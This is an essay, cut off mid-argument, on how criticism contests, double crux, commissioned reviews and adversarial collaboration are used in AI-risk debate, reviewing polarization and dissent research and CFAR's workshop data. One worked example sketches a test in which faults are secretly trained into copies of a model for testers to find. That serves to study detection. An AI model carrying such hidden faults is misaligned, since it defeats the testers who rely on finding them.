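# Criticism contests, double crux and adversarial collaboration in AI risk discussion: what they changed and whether they work

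## The problem of insular discussion and the devices used against it

Criticism contests, double crux conversations, commissioned reviews and adversarial collaborations are four ways to bring disagreement into a discussion among people who mostly agree. Since about 2016, people who worry about catastrophe from artificial intelligence have used all four to test their own beliefs, sometimes with help from people who think the worry is overblown. They usually mean an existential catastrophe, either human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover.

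Two camps recur in the studies: the concerned, who give such a catastrophe a substantial probability this century, and the sceptics, who give it a very low one. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used these labels in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, for which they brought together eleven people from each camp for eight weeks in 2023. The sceptics had earlier put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The researchers chose concerned participants who were likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. "Sceptic" is a slightly unfair label, since several of the eleven sceptics called themselves worried, and one said that for them "a 1% risk is a high risk".

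Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a proven record of accuracy "over short time horizons" (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*). The restriction to short horizons matters because nobody has a track record on questions that resolve in 2100.

### How like-minded discussion goes wrong

*The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) gathers evidence that when a group starts out on one side of a question, discussion often leaves its members with a more extreme view in the same direction. This runs against the common-sense expectation that a group should end up wiser than any one member, since each knows something the others do not. Psychologists call the effect group polarization, a term that is a little misleading because the group moves together towards one pole instead of splitting.

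The first experiments concerned risk. J. A. F. Stoner gave male graduate students of industrial management twelve problems. In one, a person with a secure job for life could move to a new company with an uncertain future, and the students had to say how likely the company must be to prove financially sound before the move made sense. They answered alone, then agreed on an answer as a group, then answered alone again. In twelve of the thirteen groups, the joint answers were riskier than the members' own had been. When the students answered alone again, 39% had moved towards risk, 16% had moved towards caution, and the rest had not changed. Later experimenters easily produced shifts towards caution with other problems, such as whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. Groups shifted in the direction their members already leaned, and those that leaned further at the start also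 shifted further.

There are two standard explanations. One, persuasive arguments theory, can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose ten equally good arguments bear on whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, five on each side. Someone who knew none of them would say 10%, and each argument moves a person five percentage points up or down. Five friends each know three of the arguments for catastrophe, though not the same three, and all know the same single argument against, so each starts at 20%. When they talk, they share all five arguments for catastrophe but still only one against, and everyone moves to 30%, although a person who had heard all ten arguments would say 10%.

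Each friend in that room acted reasonably in taking account of a sound argument, which illustrates Sunstein's point that entirely rational processes can lead people towards mistakes. A very careful friend might have allowed for the group's one-sidedness, but she would have had to guess the weight of arguments that no one had raised.

Social comparison theory explains how a group's views can shift without any exchange of arguments. Suppose the same five friends admire people who face up to danger, and each likes to think they are a bit more clear-eyed than average. Each arrives with an estimate of 20% and thinks it bold. When they go round the table and everyone says 20%, each sees that the estimate is ordinary and edges up to 25%. A group of sceptics who admire a cool head would lower their estimates in the same way. In experiments, people who merely learned one another's positions shifted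 about half as far as people do after a discussion. Sunstein warns that this finding does not prove the theory, because people can also treat others' opinions as evidence.

Groups also tend to dwell on what everyone already knows and neglect what only a few members know, according to Quillette's *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019), so a member who had read a good rebuttal might never mention it. Agreement makes people more confident as well. Sunstein cites work by Chip Heath and Richard Gonzalez in which people grew surer of their decisions after talking to others, but the decisions didn't improve.

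This applies mainly to matters of judgment. Groups do not typically polarize over problems with demonstrably correct answers, such as those in mathematics, according to *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020). Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe depend almost entirely on judgment.

The obvious remedy is to put opponents in the same room, and the two theories make opposite predictions about what will happen. If people mostly move toward the position their own side admires, the two halves of a divided group should drift further apart. If they mostly respond to arguments, the halves should move closer together, because each now hears arguments it was missing. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments, with 455 undergraduates, in which the halves moved closer together by much more than one-sided groups usually polarize.

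That is encouraging for anyone who wants to bring AI sceptics and people worried about AI together, but the effect was smaller for better known topics. Opposed groups converged most on obscure facts, such as the population of the United States in 1900, and least on well-known public controversies, such as capital punishment. Sunstein suggests that people have already heard both sides of a famous controversy, so one more discussion adds little. The same is probably true of people who have argued about AI risk online for ten years.

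The laboratory results also don't show what happens in a community whose members talk to each other for years. Repeated meetings would presumably push people further each time, but Sunstein offers this only as a thought experiment and knew of no study that had tested it. *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017) still listed as open questions how polarization interacts with the ordinary pressure towards consensus and how it depends on who talks to whom.

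### Signs of the problem in AI risk discussion

Participants on both sides have noticed similar insularity. At the end of the 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for each camp's three best arguments. A sceptic under the alias Blake answered that the concerned team "spends too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity", where it works through doom scenarios from theory. This charge deserves somewhat less weight because it came from an opponent who had been asked for arguments.

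Peter McCluskey's remark is harder to discount because it is an admission. *The Extinction Tournament* (Alexander, 2023) describes McCluskey as one of the superforecasters more worried about AI in a 2022 forecasting tournament. McCluskey wrote afterwards that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought the recent advances were hype. He was "unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped". Hearing mostly one side had limited his exposure to opposing arguments and left him out of practice at making his own case to people who doubted it.

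*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured a neighbouring divide, between AI safety, which includes the work on existential risk, and AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased systems. It mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two. The fields are less separate than these figures suggest, since about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both. AI ethics researchers are also not necessarily sceptics about extinction. The study shows that AI safety researchers mostly work with each other, which is a condition for polarization. Showing polarization itself would require the same people's risk estimates from before and after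 years of discussion.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* attributes the isolation to a choice by researchers worried about existential risk to build their own intellectual ecosystem, without academia's baggage but perhaps also without some of its strengths. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists prize competitions, along with web forums, forecasting and research papers, among the ways the field developed and spread its ideas. Prizes were therefore already familiar to people in these circles when they wanted criticism.

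### Four devices

In a criticism contest, an organiser invites anyone to criticise a body of ideas and pays for the entries that a panel of judges finds most valuable. This format assumes that some potential critics stay silent because nobody asks for their criticism or rewards it. In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) set aside $100,000 for criticism of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that has strongly influenced AI safety. They argued that careful criticism is scarce because it is often thankless work, and that people in their network hear mostly from one another. They suggested several formats, including red teaming, in which a person or group is asked to find faults in a plan, argument or organisation they may privately agree with. Psychologists have tested whether assigned criticism works as well as criticism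 from people who believe what they are saying.

Double crux is a technique for conversations between two people who disagree. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about a larger question. Suppose Ana expects an AI catastrophe and Ben does not. Ana would stop expecting one if she came to believe that engineers will notice dangerous behaviour in time to correct it, and Ben would start to worry if he came to believe that they will not. The claim about the engineers is a double crux because it is a crux for both of them, so they can argue about it and set the catastrophe aside for a while. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills in workshops, developed the technique and called its own written account a "folk recipe", with the core idea fairly settled and the execution still in flux. The technique is based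 on the assumption that the two sides have enough arguments but lack understanding, and so argue about points that would change neither side's mind.

Rosenberg and colleagues used the word "crux" more narrowly than people do in conversation, where any claim that would overturn someone's view can be a crux, however far-fetched. In their study, a good crux also needed a fair chance of coming true, because they wanted the questions whose answers would change people's views most on average.

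In a commissioned review, an organisation picks a reviewer and pays them to examine a single argument thoroughly. This assumes that people lack incentives to criticise. A competent outsider has a job and little reason to spend weeks on somebody else's long case for danger, while an insider may have reasons to be polite. Some evidence suggests that unpaid checking is rare. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of keeping an AI system's goals compatible with human values, and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red team for its central claim. Navaie coded this small pilot alone, and the true rate could be as high as about 28% within its margin of error. Payment gives the reviewer time, but the organisation commissioning the review still chooses who does it.

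Adversarial collaboration is the most demanding of these devices for participants. People who disagree settle beforehand what evidence would count, then gather or assess it together. Often a neutral umpire first has each side show that it can describe the other's view fairly. The method rests on the assumption that the two sides lack agreed tests and so can explain away any result. Vaintrob and colleagues used the term more loosely, for opponents who work together to clarify their disagreements. That version is much easier to organise, but participants do not commit in advance to tests that could count against them.

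### Five yardsticks

Because each device is meant to repair a different fault, success can mean at least five things:

- New criticism: the device brought in an argument or a critic that the discussion had lacked.
- Understanding: each side can state the other's case in terms that the other side accepts.
- Belief change: people's opinions or stated probabilities moved, and moved because of the device.
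- Decisions: someone spent money, time or influence differently afterwards.
- Accuracy: people's judgments came closer to the truth.

Fresh criticism does not reliably lead to understanding, understanding to agreement, or agreement to better choices. In the 2023 study, each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as that side had put them, yet the two sides' median forecasts still finished at 0.12% and 20%. Even people who understand each other perfectly may not converge if they weigh the same argument differently.

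Convergence does not guarantee accuracy. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a sceptic gives an event a 2% chance of happening by 2030, a concerned colleague gives it 30%, and after talking they settle on 25%. If the event does not happen, their average error rises from about 0.045 before the talk (0.0004 for the sceptic and 0.09 for the colleague) to 0.0625 after it. Had they settled on the midpoint of 16%, it would have fallen to about 0.026. One event proves little about anyone's skill, and the question of catastrophe by 2100 has no outcome to score yet. Researchers studying accuracy therefore have to use questions that resolve sooner and hope that skill on those carries over.

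Beliefs also do not always determine decisions. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies and to a 25% chance, since both are far too high. If that is right, two people can stay far apart in their forecasts and still want the same policy. Minds can also change without any change in decisions, as when a judge awards a prize to an essay that changed her mind but the organisation it criticised carries on as before. Vaintrob and colleagues seem to have recognised this difficulty. They told judges to reward work that changed the judges' minds about something important, but described actual changes as the contest's ultimate goal.

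## Laboratory experiments on assigned and genuine dissent

A group can add dissent either by assigning someone to argue against whatever the others favour, as red teams often do, or by bringing in someone who really disagrees, as Rosenberg and colleagues did when they recruited their sceptics. Psychologists and management researchers have tested both methods in the laboratory. Most of their experiments suggest that an assigned critic is better than none, and that someone who really holds the minority view is better still. Only some of the experiments tested whether the group reached the right answer.

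### Assigned critics

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue a position they may not hold. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which from 1587 had one advocate argue for making a candidate a saint and another, the devil's advocate, argue against. In a related technique, dialectical inquiry, the critic must also offer a rival proposal.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of MBA students work on a business strategy case, and compared both techniques with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. The groups with an assigned critic made better recommendations, based on better assumptions, but members of the consensus groups were happier and keener to keep working together. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with what its members had produced alone. Groups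 that used either technique did better than their members' average, but the study detected no such gain for consensus groups.

It is less clear whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy works better. The 1986 experiment favoured dialectical inquiry on the quality of assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found the opposite with 25 groups in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, although their devil's advocacy groups took longer to finish a plan. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier research found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not.

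This does not prove that the disagreement itself helped. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that these techniques also impose a structure on the discussion, and a group might benefit from any procedure that made it work through a decision step by step.

### Devil's advocates against authentic dissenters

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who had doubted the devil's advocate technique for years, began to compare it with authentic dissent in 1998. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people sat in fours with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They chose among eight levels of compensation, the highest over $525,000, and everyone started below $150,000. Each participant saw messages that seemed to come from the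 other three, but the researchers had written them in advance. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed as well, argued sincerely for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used the same words.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the authentic dissenter wrote more thoughts of their own and gave balanced attention to both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate wrote more in support of their original position. Nemeth thought the latter group seemed to be "convincing themselves that they were right all along".

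If she is right, role-played dissent can strengthen the view it is meant to challenge. But she compares the devil's advocate with the authentic dissenter. To show that the devil's advocate made people more entrenched, the evidence would also have to show that they defended their view more than people who met no dissent. Listing more thoughts in favour of a low award also doesn't show that people would lower the award.

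Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate would do better if people knew that she believed what she was arguing. Groups of four discussed a management problem over eight rounds, while an accomplice typed objections from a script. Some participants did not know the devil's advocate's real opinion, some knew that she agreed with the majority, and some knew that she believed her own argument. Others read the same objections from a dissenter who had not been assigned the role. Only this authentic dissenter led people to come up with more solutions, and more creative ones. The devil's advocate was equally ineffective whatever participants knew about her real opinion.

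Surprisingly, the same belief, stated in the same words, lost its effect once someone had asked the dissenter to argue for it. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't really argue with a person who is pretending. This explanation works well for a devil's advocate who secretly agrees with the majority, but less well for one who everybody knows is sincere.

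Having more ideas does not always lead to a better decision. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues question whether more creative solutions are necessarily better, and warn that a dissenting opinion may affect people differently when they encounter it alone than when they argue about it in a group.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in real groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others one disagreed. The researchers had some of the groups use devil's advocacy. Decision-making groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already like, and real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent this. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, presumably because people see little reason to look for contrary evidence when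 everyone agrees with them.

Researchers still assess the devil's advocate differently. *Better Than Individuals?* (O'Connor and Nemeth, 2019) reviews the evidence and concludes that dissent should be authentic to stimulate thinking. *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?* (McIntyre, Hales and Moon, 2026), which introduces a questionnaire measuring how readily people take on the role, starts from the claim that a devil's advocate improves group decisions. Both can be right, because the favourable studies usually compare a devil's advocate with no critic, while Nemeth compares one with a critic who sincerely disagrees.

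### Hidden profiles

To test whether dissent makes groups more accurate, researchers need a task with a right answer that members can find only by combining what they know. In such a task, called a hidden profile, everyone knows some of the facts, and each member also has a few that nobody else has.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used a case in which a three-person committee chooses an airline pilot from four candidates. Each candidate has ten traits, such as being able to concentrate for long periods or being known as a know-it-all. Each committee member learns only six of the ten. Candidate C is the best. Candidates A, B and D all follow the same pattern, so A can stand for all three:

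| | Candidate A | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|
| Traits that all three members know | 4 good, 0 bad | 1 good, 3 bad |
| Extra traits that each member alone knows | 0 good, 2 bad | 2 good, 0 bad |
| What each member sees | 4 good, 2 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
| What the group knows between them | 4 good, 6 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |

Each member sensibly prefers A to C before the discussion. If they discuss only what they all know, C looks even worse, because the shared information gives A four good traits and no bad ones, and C one good trait and three bad ones. C looks better than A only if the members mention the facts that each of them alone knows. In pretests, 87% of students who saw all the information chose C, compared with 11% of those who saw one member's share.

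This resembles the fault that persuasive arguments theory describes, except that here someone in the group always has the missing argument. Even so, groups are bad at the task. When Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced it in 1985, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when members had to pool it. Brodbeck and colleagues (2020) still write that groups often fail to use their full potential.

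Stasser and Titus had also expected disagreement to help, but groups designed to split into two camps succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups designed to agree. One possible reason is that Stasser and Titus gave people conflicting facts and assumed conflicting opinions would follow. By a later calculation, at most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended mix of opinions.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues avoided this problem by first asking 447 students which pilot they preferred, then forming groups of three on the basis of the answers. Technical trouble with the videotapes cost them 14 groups and left 135. The number that chose the best candidate depended heavily on who was in the group:

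- Every member had all the facts: 19 of 19 groups.
- All three preferred the same wrong candidate: 2 of 28 groups (7%).
- They disagreed, but all preferred wrong candidates: 12 of 46 groups (26%).
- They disagreed, and one of them preferred the best candidate: 26 of 42 groups (62%).

So groups whose members were all wrong did better if they were wrong in different ways. This result is the most relevant to anyone thinking of inviting a critic they expect to be mistaken, but the evidence for it is not very strong. If disagreement made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in 23. The evidence that having a member who favours the best candidate helps is much stronger. That member had no more information than the others and could not have proved alone that the candidate was the best.

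The amount of disagreement did not matter. Groups in which one member disagreed with the other two did about as well as groups in which each member wanted a different pilot.

The videotapes suggest why the like-minded groups failed. Members of one group told each other whom they preferred, saw that they agreed and chose that candidate without exchanging any facts. Four of the like-minded groups never mentioned anything about C. On average, like-minded groups talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54% of the available information, while groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes and mentioned 71%. The disagreeing groups also spent less of their time repeating facts that suited the speaker, and their members learned nearly twice as many facts from each other. They did better because they talked more about C. Talking more is probably not enough, since more intense discussion did not noticeably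 improve decisions in several other hidden-profile experiments.

Klocke (2007) also found that dissent improved decisions on a hidden profile when groups had no other help, but its effects on bias were mixed.

### Like-minded and mixed deliberation

Most political questions have no agreed correct answer, so experiments on political deliberation measure how opinions change. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 Colorado citizens in groups, some from liberal-leaning Boulder and others from conservative-leaning Colorado Springs. The groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three topics, the liberals moved further left and the conservatives further right, which widened the gap between the two cities. Opinions within the groups also became more alike.

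*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more uniform after deliberation. This suggests that people had changed their minds and were not just saying what their neighbours wanted to hear.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed a different format, the deliberative poll. The organisers invite a random sample of the public, give everyone briefing material setting out each side's arguments, and divide them into mixed small groups with a moderator. Participants also question experts with opposing views. They answer the same questionnaire before and after, and never have to agree on a verdict. In a British poll on crime in 1994, the share of participants who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. Sunstein discussed Fishkin's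 polls in *The Law of Group Polarization* and found no systematic tendency to polarize, since opinions moved towards the starting average in some cases and away from it in others.

The mixed groups may not be the only reason polarization fell. Fishkin's format also uses a moderator and briefing material and doesn't ask for a group verdict, and each of these could have reduced polarization. A deliberative poll also can't show that the new opinions are more accurate. If the briefing material is slanted, participants may all move in the wrong direction.

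### Paid critics and recruited opponents

These results suggest that a paid critic is better than no critic but worse than an opponent who believes the criticism. Readers may see the paid critic as playing a part and respond by rehearsing arguments for their own position.

Some paid critics are not devil's advocates. People who enter a criticism contest choose their own target, and many presumably had the complaint before they heard about the prize. A commissioned reviewer may be free to conclude that the argument is sound. Nemeth's experiments did not test critics like these, but they did produce a discouraging result. Being asked to speak was enough to make a devil's advocate ineffective, even when the advocate sincerely held the position. Readers might discount a critique in the same way if they think the prize money motivated it.

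Working seriously on a critique may reduce this problem. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that spending days on a serious written case against one's own decision comes close to authentic dissent. Critics may also come to believe what they write. *Devil's advocate or advocate of oneself* (2001) reports two studies in which people argued for a view they did not hold. They persuaded themselves more when they thought it was a minority view than when they thought most people shared it. Someone paid to defend an unpopular position on AI risk might therefore become an authentic dissenter.

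Recruited opponents should do better, making discussions longer and bringing out more information even if they turn out to be wrong. The 2006 experiment also suggests that a single dissenter might provide most of the benefit, if that person speaks up. It is weaker evidence about a meeting between two equal camps, such as the eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study. That arrangement is closer to the one Stasser and Titus tried without success, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues left the effect of such opposing factions to further research.

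A recruited opponent may also fail to change the decision. After the Church abolished the office of devil's advocate in 1983, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, a fierce critic of Mother Teresa, to argue against making her a saint. It heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that Hitchens led the Church to examine the evidence more carefully.

The laboratory results are least reliable for predicting whether dissent would make judgments about AI risk more accurate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told their students that one candidate was clearly the best, and chose traits that almost everyone would class as good or bad. Once a group had shared all the facts, the answer was fairly obvious. People who are sceptical of AI risk and people who are worried about it can know the same facts about AI and still disagree about what they imply, so pooling information may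 help them much less.

The students also parted after about 100 minutes. In groups that stay together, authentic dissent tends to cause conflict and weaken cohesion, and some members may withdraw from the task or the group. People in organisations often keep quiet about disagreements, partly because they worry about how others will judge them. A researcher whose friends and colleagues all worry about AI has far more reason to keep quiet than a student choosing a pilot in a hypothetical exercise.

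## Double crux: the procedure and the evidence from workshops

Open disagreement helped laboratory groups reach better answers, but in groups that stay together it also tends to cause conflict. Double crux is an attempt to keep the disagreement without the conflict. CFAR was teaching it by October 2015, and Duncan Sabien, who then directed CFAR's curriculum, gave the first full public account in *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017). Eli Tyre, another instructor, has spent a lot of time developing the technique, according to LessWrong's short reference entry *double crux*.

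### How a conversation goes

Two people need a disagreement and, ideally, an agreement to follow the method. CFAR also asks them to accept that they might be wrong, to assume good faith, to be curious, and to believe that the question has a true answer. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. Opposite views will do, and so will different probabilities, such as 60% and 90%.
2. Make it concrete. Define the terms, pick a specific case, and where possible argue about what someone should do.
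3. Look for cruxes. Each person lists the claims that would change their mind, and the two compare lists, looking for a shared claim that they disagree about. They can also search together.
4. Check the claim. Each imagines learning that they were wrong about it, and asks whether their mind would really change.
5. Repeat with the new claim, until they reach something they can look up or test.

A draft of *The Basic Double Crux Pattern* gives an easy example of the check. Alex tells a facilitator that if tea turned out to cause cancer, people shouldn't drink it, and the facilitator announces a double crux. According to the draft, real conversations often go less smoothly.

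Ana expects an AI catastrophe and Ben does not. They can't settle that question in an afternoon, so they look for a decision they disagree about. Ana thinks an AI company should hold back its next model until outside testers have searched it for hidden faults. Ben thinks this would waste everyone's time.

Ana and Ben make their lists separately. Ana's includes the claim that a model could pass the company's tests and still have a serious hidden fault, and Ben's includes the claim that the tests would catch any such fault, so they have found a double crux. Ben then imagines learning that the tests miss faults, and realises that he would care only if the faults were of a kind that models really develop, so they add that condition.

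The claim is still vague, so they repeat the process and design a test. A separate team will take ten copies of a model and train a hidden fault into five of them, choosing faults that have turned up in real systems. The company's testers will have two weeks and won't know which copies are faulty. Ben predicts that the testers will find at least four of the five with no more than one false alarm, and Ana predicts that they won't. Both agree that the company should release its model without waiting if Ben is right and wait if Ana is right.

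Ana and Ben have found a question they can answer in two weeks, but the answer is only loosely relevant to the question they started with. Neither has changed their mind about whether to expect a catastrophe. Ana could turn out to be wrong about the new question and still expect one, perhaps because she also worries about companies that hardly test at all.

CFAR counts finding the double crux as a success even before anyone runs the test, because the two people now agree about what the answer would imply. If they can't find one, for instance because each person has eight reasons and any five would be enough to support their view, CFAR says they should acknowledge this and carry on in whatever way seems best.

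One person can also try the method on someone who has never heard of it, but CFAR warns that this is harder. Someone who is already angry may suspect a trap when asked to discuss the reasons for their beliefs.

### The reasoning behind it

People who argue to win have an incentive to hide what their beliefs depend on. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien imagines someone hiding their real reason in a list of eleven, hoping the opponent will waste time on the other ten. Both people also work hard to guess what the other's view depends on, when each could simply tell the other. In double crux, each person looks for the weak points in their own view. Dan, the CFAR staff member responsible for evaluating its work, described this as Alice trying to change Alice's mind, with Bob helping.

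All this requires good faith, which Sabien defends by analogy to guessing the colour of each marble in a bag of marbles, 70% black and 30% white. Guessing black every time works best and gets 70% right, while guessing white at random 30% of the time gets only 58% right. In the same way, if most people mean well, assuming good faith every time leads to the fewest misjudgments. But the analogy treats all mistakes as equally bad. Someone who would lose a lot by trusting the wrong person might sensibly accept misjudging more people who mean well.

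Sabien also appeals to a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose two ideal reasoners start with the same probabilities for everything and then learn different things. Suppose also that their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Aumann proved that these probabilities must then be equal.

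Two people can reach agreement by sharing only their probabilities, without exchanging any arguments. Suppose Ana and Ben both start at 50% on whether a model is dangerous, and each privately runs a separate test that is right 80% of the time. Ana's result is "dangerous", so she moves to 80%, and Ben's is "safe", so he moves to 20%. They then tell each other only these two numbers. Each can work out what the other's test showed, and because the results cancel out, both return to 50%.

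The proof starts with all the situations compatible with what is common knowledge between Ana and Ben. Ana's private information might differ between these situations, but her probability for the event is the same in all of them, because it is itself common knowledge. Her average across them is therefore that same number. This average is the probability of the event given only the common knowledge, which is the same for Ana and Ben because they started with the same beliefs. Ben's number equals it by the same reasoning, so the two numbers must match.

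Real people start from different assumptions, make mistakes, and can't be sure that others are honest or competent. When Ben says 2%, Ana can't tell whether he has evidence she lacks, started from different assumptions or reasoned badly. She has to ask him for his reasons, and double crux is one way to do so. Sabien acknowledges that the theorem needs idealised assumptions. The theorem also gives no reason to expect that a disagreement will come down to one claim, which is what double crux is meant to find.

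### What the workshops measured

CFAR's most precise figures come from a questionnaire that Dan reported. Workshop participants paired off, found a disagreement and spent about 20 minutes trying to double crux, with a few staff on hand to help. Of 124 people, 49% said they had found a double crux. They rated the conversation 7.82 out of 10 on average for being valuable, productive or something they learned from.

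| Participants | Number | Average rating of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Found a double crux | 61 | 8.08 |
| Did not clearly find one | 63 | 7.56 |
| Found a disagreement easily | 86 | 8.14 |
| Had difficulty finding a disagreement | 38 | 7.08 |

People who found a double crux rated their conversation about half a point higher than those who didn't. People who easily found something to disagree about rated it a full point higher than those who struggled. Finding a good disagreement may therefore have mattered more than finding a double crux, although people who easily found a disagreement could have differed in other ways. The questionnaire had no questions about whether participants had changed their minds or could describe their partner's view. There was also no comparison group that simply talked for 20 minutes, and people in such a group might have enjoyed it just as much.

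Tyre ran longer practice sessions of half a day or a full day. He reported that participants in the full-day sessions became much more skilled, judging by his own impression and a count of "successfully resolved" conversations. He did not give the count or define "resolved". He had seen double crux settle disagreements completely, but most of the cases he could recall were between CFAR staff, who knew the technique very well. In one real conversation, two people disagreed about open borders, and one of them turned out to think that open borders would bring hardly any more immigrants than existing US policy. They settled that question with published statistics and a rough estimate.

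CFAR also made one informal comparison at a workshop. Tyre and Lauren Lee taught double crux to half the participants in the usual way, while Sabien talked to the other half about how truth-seeking conversations go wrong and what a good one needs. By Sabien's account, the double crux half did noticeably better when the participants later tried to resolve intellectual disagreements.

This is the closest thing to a controlled test, and it deserves more weight than the testimonials. But Sabien did not report how many people took part, how CFAR divided them or who judged the conversations. The two halves also had different teachers, and Sabien himself pointed out that nobody had told his half to turn their disagreements into concrete observations or predictions.

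That omission could explain much of the result. Tyre later estimated that about 60% of the power of double crux comes from being specific, in *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*. If he is right, people who had only learned to make their disagreements concrete might have done nearly as well as the double crux half. Sabien wrote in the handbook that the technique "has yet to receive formal study", and no controlled trial seems to have appeared by October 2026.

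### Whether beliefs have cruxes

Gregory Lewis, who had worked in public health, criticised the technique in *Contra double crux* in October 2017, and several people from CFAR replied. His main objection was that thoughtful people rarely hold a view on a difficult question because of one claim. For example, he doubts that God exists, partly because evil exists. If someone refuted the argument from evil, he would expect to remain fairly sceptical for other reasons. A believer who accepted the argument might also go on believing. If cruxes are rare, a claim that is a crux for both people will be rarer still.

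A claim can also be a crux for only one person in a disagreement. Lewis had a bet with Carl Shulman about the quality of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from AI. Lewis expected that losing would substantially improve his opinion of the institute's work. If Shulman lost, he might still think well of it because of other evidence.

Sabien replied that most people do not weigh many considerations carefully, but collect extra justifications because a list of twenty reasons looks more impressive than one. Sabien added that a single reason often far outweighs the rest. A CFAR instructor later estimated from the instructors' experience that one belief carries something like 60 to 90% of the weight "a surprising amount of the time", perhaps in a third of cases, but nobody has measured this.

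Tyre replied that many reasons can depend on one hidden assumption. He has many reasons to think falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, such as textbooks and school experiments. If he learned he was on the moon, all of them would become irrelevant. Similarly, a sceptic's many reasons for not worrying about AI might all rest on the assumption that AI systems will remain tools that people direct.

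The one-third figure suggests that double cruxes are rare. If each person has a crux a third of the time, and the two are independent, both will have one in about 11% of disagreements. The two cruxes must also match. A reader of the handbook suggested that a real double crux should then exist about 5% of the time, and the instructor agreed that this sounded about right. In 2017, Sabien had written that he would lean towards dropping the technique if people could find double cruxes in only 10 to 25% of disagreements, and that a figure below 10% would confuse him.

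The 5% figure is hard to reconcile with the 49% of workshop participants who said they had found a double crux. Perhaps people at workshops choose unusually suitable disagreements. A sceptical reader suggested another possibility, that an eager student and an admired teacher might talk themselves into a crux that isn't really there. The instructor found this plausible, but said his estimate of how often beliefs have a crux already allowed for it. If the 5% figure held for the workshop pairs, about nine in ten of the people who reported a double crux had found something looser.

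There is also a structural reason to expect few double cruxes about AI risk. One of the handbook's readers distinguished beliefs that need several things to be true from beliefs that any one of several things could support, and guessed that when one side holds the first kind, the other side often holds the second. Suppose a catastrophe requires that companies build extremely capable AI, that its goals conflict with ours, and that nobody stops it in time. Ana gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, so she puts the chance of catastrophe at 73%. Ben gives each step 30% and arrives at about 3%.

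If Ana adopted Ben's figure for any one step, her estimate would fall to 24% and she would no longer expect a catastrophe, so every step is a crux for her. No step is a crux for Ben, because adopting Ana's figure for any one of them would raise his estimate only to about 8%. The pattern would reverse if Ana believed in many separate routes to catastrophe, any of which would be enough, and Ben had to believe that all of them were blocked.

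### Whether the word "crux" adds anything

Lewis also argued that "crux" is a worse version of a familiar idea, the strong consideration. To show the difference, he derived the rule that you should never be more confident of a belief than of its crux, because by your own account the belief can't be true unless the crux is. Suppose Ana is 90% sure that the company should wait for outside testers, and she calls it a crux that the company's own tests miss serious faults. If she is only 60% sure that they do, she should be at most 60% sure that the company should wait.

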